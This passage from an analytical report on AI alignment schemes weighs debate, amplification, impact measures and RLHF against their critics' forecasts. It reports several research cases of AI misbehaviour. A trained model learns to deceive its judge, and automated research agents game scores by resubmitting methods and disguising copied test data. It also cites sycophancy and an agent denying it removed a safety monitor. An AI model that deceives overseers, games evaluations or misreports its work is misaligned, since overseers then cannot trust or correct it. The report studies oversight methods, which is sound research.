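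The experiment also tested whether Bob could learn to tell the truth persuasively. Given the correct answers during training, Bob quickly learned to recognize wrong solutions but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge that they were wrong. A more capable debater would not necessarily fix this, since the difficulty lies at least partly with the judge.

Models filled the role of the trusted human judge in this experiment. Kenton and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some reason to think people would be better judges than small models, but they would also be far more expensive. It is also unclear whether the benefit extends beyond mathematics to questions about values, where a plausible argument is harder to tell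 from a sound one. The study was a research trial, so it does not show whether Google or any other company uses debate to train its products.

### Amplification under other names

Some people argue that amplification is already happening. Companies use each generation of models to help train the next, and if an aligned model can help people align a slightly stronger one, the process can repeat. This is almost the same as the inductive argument for amplification. Supporters sometimes cite *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone.

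That result supports one assumption of amplification, that a person with a model can outperform the model alone. But the researchers did not train a new model on the combined answers or check whether a model would stay aligned over several rounds, so the experiment is not evidence that the induction works. Bowman and colleagues called the chat method "a trivial baseline strategy".

Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that amplification was very similar to Expert Iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, except that amplification had no outside objective such as winning a game.

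By this test, training a model on its own longer reasoning is a form of Expert Iteration. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, an automatic checker compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Kenton and colleagues used this method in their comparison run with correct answers. Like amplification, the method uses extra computation to get a better answer and then trains the model on the result. But it judges reasoning by an answer key, where amplification relied on human judgment. The method is usually meant to make models more capable, and it can be used only on questions whose answers someone can already check.

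Teams of agents resemble another part of the scheme, the group of helpers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes such a team at Anthropic. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to correct faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posted the result to a shared forum. In one test, the agents removed 23.3 percent of a model's sycophancy with the forum and 17.1 percent without it. The experimenters ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but it fits the assumption that copies of a model achieve more by sharing their work.

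However, the agents did not learn from the team's combined answers. They trained other models, and methods were judged by their scores on safety tests. People chose the faults and built or selected the tests, but did not coordinate the agents. When the experimenters gave agents a human researcher's idea to start from, the results were no better.

Chen and colleagues also used one model to align a slightly more capable one, which is the closest of these examples to the inductive argument. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability, and the early version of Opus scored 158. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, removed 65 percent of the misbehaviour that an automated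 audit had found, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus.

| Practice | Does a trusted person anchor it? | Is there an outside reward? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification as proposed | Yes, by dividing questions and combining answers | No | Safety and ability |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Yes, by rating summaries at each level | No | Mainly safety |
| Training on long reasoning | No | Yes, an answer key | Usually ability |
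| Agent teams at Anthropic | Only by setting the tests and rules | Yes, test scores | Safety |
| Sonnet 5 aligning Opus 4.8 | Only by choosing the faults and the audit | Yes, audit scores | Safety |

The presence of an outside reward separates these practices more than their aims do. Christiano and colleagues wanted amplification both to let models perform new tasks and to avoid rewarding crude substitutes for what people want. Chen and colleagues chose their problem because an objective test, "not a fallible human", could show whether a fix worked. They say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind of work amplification was proposed for.

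The same study shows why a reliable test matters. The experimenters found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Some other agents tried to disguise training data that copied a test. A second model reviewed the agents' work for such tricks, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. On a question with no independent test, the designer would have to detect the deception from the reasoning alone.

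The Opus result is also a single step between two models of nearly equal ability. The 65 percent figure is the best of many attempts, measured by the same audit score that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covers only ten kinds of fault. Sonnet 5 was not stronger than the model it trained, as the supervisor in amplification is, and it relied on the audit to show which data worked. If later models learned to hide their faults from the audit, repeating the process would not correct those faults.

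### When did models become good enough?

The dates for debate fit well with the explanation that the schemes were premature. Irving and colleagues were waiting for models that could hold a conversation. Bowman's group used human debaters until about 2023, Khan and colleagues replaced them with models in 2024, and Kenton and colleagues trained a large model by debate in 2026. Bowman said in 2023 that models were still too weak to debate graduate-level science, but by May 2026 Elasky and colleagues described graduate-level science as something the best models do successfully. Each step followed an improvement in models by a year or two, as one would expect if capability had been holding the research back.

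This explanation fits amplification less well. In 2021, GPT-3 could already answer small pieces of a large question and use the answers to help human raters. It was probably too weak for an open-ended task such as comparing transit designs, because a person would have had to correct most of the subquestions and answers. But since about 2024, models have been able to hold a three-round argument about a story or solve hard programming problems, and such models can surely suggest subquestions for a person to approve. Researchers could have repeated the book experiment with a model that chose its own way to divide the text and then learned to summarize a book directly. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 review of earlier work describes a long series of debate trials but mentions amplification only by citing the 2018 proposal.

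Some tasks for today's models are already hard to judge. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research, long records of a coding agent's actions, and trade-offs between values. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where models perform worse than on checkable problems and developers still depend on expert labels or ratings by other models. Amplification is worth trying on these tasks, even if today's models are arguably still not the ones it was meant for and existing methods are good enough to sell a product. Developers arguably have little reason to use it where people or automatic checkers can still judge the work.

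Greater capability can also make supervision harder, because a model that is better at helping its supervisor is also better at finding the supervisor's weaknesses. In the 2026 debate experiment, the model without a critic began slightly worse than its judge at mathematics, soon overtook it, and then learned to deceive it. Waiting for stronger models therefore could not have been enough to make either scheme work. Researchers also had to find rules that kept the judge reliable, which for debate took several more years of experiments.

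Impact measures are a separate case because their early tests did not need language, although Overman and Bayati could later use language models as evaluators. Language models now provide part of the real-world description that the gridworld agents lacked, but they do not determine which baseline to use.

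## Did adversarial review predict their fate?

Critics found serious faults in amplification and impact measures, and no developer is known to have used either scheme in a product. Whether this shows the critics were right depends on the claim being tested: that a scheme would fail if someone used it, that nobody would use it, or that criticism would keep people from using it.

Most critics claimed only that a scheme would fail. Whether its disuse supports their claim depends on why nobody used it. Similarly, an engineer who says a planned bridge would collapse isn't proved right if the town runs out of money and never builds it.

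| Why the scheme went unused | It would fail if used | Nobody would use it | Criticism kept people from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Supported | True | Likely, if proponents name the objection |
| Costly | Untested | True, and foreseeable by anyone who estimated the cost | Unlikely |
| Premature | Untested | True so far, but may change as models improve | Unlikely |
| Overtaken | Untested, and may stay that way | True, but for a reason few critics gave | Unlikely |

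### Forecasts with dates

Few reviewers attached a date or a probability to their doubts, but Oliver Habryka left a dated prediction when he recommended a grant for Turner's research in April 2019. He wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment. Turner quoted the passage in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Habryka added that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

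The forecast was about the research, not about whether an impact penalty would work or a developer would adopt one. Its words "core" and "much" are open to interpretation, but the people with most reason to object have largely come to agree. Turner wrote in 2024 that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI, and according to the reply attributed to Krakovna, its main benefit was clarifying concepts. Habryka saw that benefit too. In March 2020 he selected Turner's series of posts, *Reframing Impact*, for special attention on LessWrong and said it had helped him think about alignment from a new perspective.

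Pessimists were less accurate on the narrower question of how far the method itself could go. Turner introduced AUP in *Towards a new impact measure* (2018), and reviewers who later returned to the post said he had taken impact measures further than they had thought possible. One said this taught them to be less confident in their own opinions on alignment. An early commenter had doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful, and noted that a penalty high enough to rule out every action would meet all but one of Turner's criteria. Within two years AUP agents were finishing tasks in gridworlds and SafeLife, which answers the doubt only for toy environments.

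Christiano questioned whether even a perfect impact measure would be enough. In a passage that Turner also quoted, he expected things to go wrong over months or years, as people relied on AI systems in a world they understood less and less. Each action in such a decline could have no more impact than the actions people intended, so an impact measure might not prevent it. Impact measures went unused, but that isn't evidence for or against his view.

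At the end of his series in 2020, Turner gave a 25 percent chance that a simple formula could prevent catastrophe, setting aside whether training would make a system follow it. He gave a 65 percent chance that some version of AUP solves side effects across an extremely wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than people. Neither forecast had a deadline. The lack of a formula after six years does not show that none exists, and nobody has tried AUP on a wide range of real tasks.

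Turner never bet that a solution would appear by the end of 2026, but both forecasts can be scored as if they were such bets. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 0 if the event did not happen. Turner's scores would be 0.25² = 0.06 and 0.65² = 0.42, an average of 0.24. Answering 50 percent to every question would average 0.25, so on this reading the forecasts were almost worthless.

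A more recent essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), forecast that alignment would come from experiment, as nearly all progress in deep learning had, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". It was therefore sceptical of Christiano's later, more mathematical work.

| Forecast | Year | Can anyone score it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka: research on impact measures will bring little concrete progress on core problems | 2019 | Roughly | Looks right |
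| Turner: 25% that a simple formula can prevent catastrophe | 2020 | No, it has no deadline | Nobody is known to have found one |
| Turner: 65% that some form of AUP solves side effects in very many real tasks | 2020 | No, nobody has run the test | Small tests only |
| Turner: 75% that powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 2020 | Not yet, since "powerful" is undefined | Open; Turner later criticized the assumption that agents pursue reward |
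| Christiano: 25–50% that he can find a scheme that survives the worst-case test | 2021 | Only if someone finds one | Open |
| *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*: alignment will come from experiment, not theory | 2023 | Partly | Fits the methods in use, which may not be enough |

### Hubinger's eleven proposals

In May 2020, Hubinger compared eleven proposals on four criteria, before anyone knew what would become of them. That makes his review a fairer test than forecasts found afterwards, since people looking back are likely to notice the ones that came true. Two of the criteria are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The third, outer alignment, is whether people would like a system that really pursued its training objective. The fourth, inner alignment, is whether training would produce such a system or one that pursued something else.

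Several of the proposals include transparency tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. Several others include relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically and training pushes that estimate down. Hubinger did not forecast which proposals developers would use, so the last column below is this report's judgement from the public record.

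| Proposal | Hubinger's main doubt | Fate by late 2026 (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in a world that rewards cooperation, with transparency tools | Agents might cooperate with each other but not with people | No known use as described |
| Amplification by imitation, with periodic checks | A model could become deceptive between checks and hide it | No known use |
| Amplification by imitation, with relaxed adversarial training | The model could learn to pass the check without being safe | No known use |
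| Amplification by approval, with relaxed adversarial training | The model could win approval by fooling people | No known use; training on ratings is a distant relative |
| Microscope AI: people study what a predictive model has learned and act on it themselves | Better-informed people might not be a substitute for AI agents | No known use in place of agents |
| STEM AI: a model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics | Limited uses, and no help in aligning other systems | No known use; companies sell general models |
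| Narrow reward modelling, with transparency tools | The agent could trick users into thinking it was doing well | Partly used: RLHF has the reward model but not the restriction to narrow tasks |
| Recursive reward modelling, with relaxed adversarial training | Nobody can easily tell how the whole tree of models would behave | Related research trials |
| Debate, with transparency tools | The truth may not be the easiest position to defend | Research trials |
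| Amplification with an added reward for performance | Rewarding answers that change what a person does could encourage trickery | No known use |
| Amplification alongside a separate agent, which developers later discard | The agent could interfere with training or escape first | No known use |

Hubinger had doubts about all eleven proposals, and developers adopted none of them in full. A reviewer who predicted that outcome for every proposal would have been right each time without being able to tell good proposals from bad. Six of the eleven are also forms of amplification and were likely to succeed or fail together, so the list contains fewer than eleven independent tests.

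His remarks on competitiveness could in principle have distinguished the proposals that developers adopted from those they didn't. He thought reward modelling had a major advantage because it needs only people's feedback, which may be easier to collect and more reliable than demonstrations. That was part of RLHF's appeal. But he credited recursive reward modelling with the same advantage, and developers did not adopt it. He also worried that narrow reward modelling's limited scope would make it less useful, but developers applied reward models to general-purpose systems.

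His specific warnings have held up better. He noted that debate would need a great many human judgments, and that a model trained to predict them could replace the human judge but might bring its own safety problems. The judge model in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment had such a problem. Without an opposing debater, the model in training learned to fool it. So Hubinger foresaw what might go wrong fairly well, but his review was a poor guide to what developers would choose.

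### RLHF as a comparison

Developers used RLHF despite serious critics, including Hassabis, who had thought it too easy to work. Hubinger's doubts about reward modelling and approval apply directly to RLHF. He warned that a model rewarded for approval might offer convincing but bad ideas. Developers will notice if these ideas fail quickly, but the method will look better than it is if the ideas take a long time to fail.

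| Predicted fault | Did it appear? | What did developers do? |
|---|---|---|
| The model exploits errors in the learned reward | Yes | Penalized the model for straying too far from its starting point |
| The model tells people what they want to hear | Yes | Kept using human feedback and looked for ways to reduce the fault |
| The model misleads people about its own work | In some reported cases, whose cause is unclear | Added monitoring and further training |
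| The system strategically deceives its evaluators and resists correction | Not established as a result of RLHF | Continued to test for it |
| The method is useful only for narrow systems | No | Applied it to general models |
| The method is too simple to work | No | Built products with it |

The critics were most clearly right about the second fault, sycophancy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) cites it to explain how a more capable model can have worse judgment if its developers train it harder to please users. The third fault is harder to assess. When an agent denies having removed a safety monitor, human ratings may not be the cause, because today's agents also learn from tasks with checkable answers.

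The criticisms of RLHF were therefore a good guide to its faults but a poor guide to whether developers would use it. Developers could see most of the faults, reduce them somewhat and still sell a better product. The most serious predicted fault is the hardest to detect, so its absence from the table's confirmed problems is weak evidence against the prediction.

The comparison with RLHF weakens any conclusion drawn from the fact that the other schemes went unused. A system trained by iterated amplification might have had every fault its critics described and still been useful, or it might have failed badly. RLHF's critics could have learned which of its faults were tolerable only by seeing it in use.

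### How much does a verdict of "flawed" tell us?

A reviewer who looks for any possible failure will find one in most schemes, including some that would work. Imagine 1,000 schemes, of which 800 would fail in practice and 200 would work. Strict reviewers report a fatal flaw in 95 percent of the bad ones, which is 760, and in 90 percent of the good ones, which is 180. The chance that a scheme they reject really is bad is

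760 / (760 + 180) = 0.81.

The probability that the scheme was bad was 80 percent before the review, so we have learned almost nothing from the verdict. If the reviewers reject only half of the good schemes, the probability that a rejected scheme is bad becomes 760 / (760 + 100), or 88 percent. The value of a rejection depends on how much more often reviewers reject bad schemes than good ones, which nobody can tell from the number of bad schemes they catch.

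| Share of good schemes that reviewers reject | Chance of failure after a verdict of "flawed" | Chance of failure if they find no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% |

Adding reviewers improves the prediction only a little. If five strict reviewers work independently and all reject a scheme, the chance that it fails rises only to 84 percent. Extra reviewers add even less if they read each other's comments before writing their own.

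These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody knows which unused schemes would have worked. But a worst-case reviewer will probably reject a large share of the schemes that would work well enough in practice. Christiano's rule excluded RLHF, which was good enough to build products on, and Hubinger found possible safety problems in every proposal he considered. Christiano could accept many false alarms because he treated a rejection as a reason to look for a better algorithm, but a rejection is a poor forecast of how a scheme would usually behave.

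A reviewer of *Towards a new impact measure* described how arguments over AUP tended to go. The reviewer would give an example in which one part of the method looked wrong, and Turner would answer that another part prevented the harm. The reviewer would reply that this other part did not capture the underlying idea, so a harmful case might still turn up. Turner could settle the matter by showing either that the method did what the idea required in all possible cases or that the idea did not matter. A counterexample is strong evidence against a scheme if nobody can answer it, but if the designer has patched it, it leaves only a suspicion that sensible people can weigh very differently.

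Cooper and colleagues have tried to make such judgments more precise. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, ethics, voting and other subjects without an answer key. Raters scored how central the disputed point was to the argument and, separately, how successfully the critique attacked that point. Cooper and colleagues think people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion, especially when they know what others have said on the subject, but concede that this is hard to justify in theory.

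One example is a critique of approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. The original argument was that voters could be honest without thinking about strategy. The critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally, and who should vote for only one of them if the third has no chance. Four raters scored the critique's correctness at 0.96 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35, because the point was not central enough to weaken the argument much.

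The translation objection to amplification is likewise correct but applies only to certain tasks, a distinction that would be lost by counting it simply as "flawed". But Cooper and colleagues' scores mostly reflect one person's judgment, because Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the other raters scored far fewer.

### Do expert reviewers agree?

A single reviewer's verdict deserves little weight if reviewers cannot agree about which proposals are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The researchers scored 135 research proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others.

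Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same one of two proposals 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, researchers who said they were strongly confident agreed with members of the other pair 68 percent of the time, but these judgments made up less than a fifth of the total. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49 percent, so discussion alone does not explain the improvement.

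Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that experts would agree with 77 percent of the 92 remaining pairs. The rate was 83 percent for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts can therefore agree quite well about clear cases, but most of the original comparisons were not clear.

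A small calculation gives a sense of what these rates imply. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two researchers each find it with probability *a* and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 53 percent implies that each researcher is right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 68 percent implies 80 percent. The true figures could be lower, because researchers with similar training may make the same mistakes. Some pairs may also have no right answer.

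In recordings of the discussions, 23 percent of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21 percent came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know about earlier work.

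A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the timetable of 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss each set of 15. Arguments about amplification and AUP went on for years, which gave people time to correct misreadings and find earlier work. But extra time does less to settle disagreements about how future systems will behave. Abstract schemes depend heavily on predictions about those systems, so reviewers may agree even less about these schemes than about a proposed experiment.

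### Did criticism keep people away?

There is little sign that outside criticism ended any of the schemes. Habryka doubted that impact measures would bring much progress and recommended funding them anyway. Irving and his colleagues responded to obfuscated arguments by designing a new form of debate. Amplification is the most plausible exception, because Christiano moved on after he saw ways it could fail, but he had found several of the most important ones himself.

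Criticism might also work indirectly, by steering new researchers elsewhere. Wentworth saw a different problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagined two new researchers. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth believed Bob had made no progress on any problem likely to matter.

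When a whole field repeats this process, it ends up working on problems that yield visible results, whether or not they are the important ones. Wentworth added that researchers often glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start and turn to something easier. He thought companies select ideas in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will favour the thinker whose views seem most compatible with building it.

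If Wentworth is right, whether researchers kept working on a scheme is weak evidence of its merits, because they could abandon a correct approach and continue with a useless one. But he assumed that most alignment research was misdirected and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also granted that the easy problems might be the right ones.

One reply called his view of debate and eliciting latent knowledge far too confident. Worst-case objections show that a method could fail, but they don't prove that a whole class of methods must fail. The reply compared this to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists class the general problem as extremely hard, but there may still be a fast method for some restricted kinds of map. The reply added that if Khan and colleagues had treated debate as unsolvable, they would never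 have published their experiments with persuasive debaters. Debate might still fail, because the objections hold or for some unrelated reason, but nobody would find out without trying it.

Useful papers alone do not answer Wentworth, since Bob has results too. The dispute is about whether such results bear on systems whose work people cannot check. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment strengthens the reply, because debate kept a fairly capable model from learning to fool its judge. The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers because they needed to find out whether the judge was being fooled. Wentworth could answer that they were still under the streetlight, but a method that failed on these problems would hardly be worth trying on harder questions.

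Later reviewers of the essay were divided. One thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems, and objected to his speculation about other researchers' mental weaknesses. Another found his description of people turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity. An organizer of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as an exception, called research on debate vitally important.

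Christiano fits neither of Wentworth's characters. Like Alice, he came to understand why his approach was hard and stopped relying on it. But he then took up eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that makes Alice give up.
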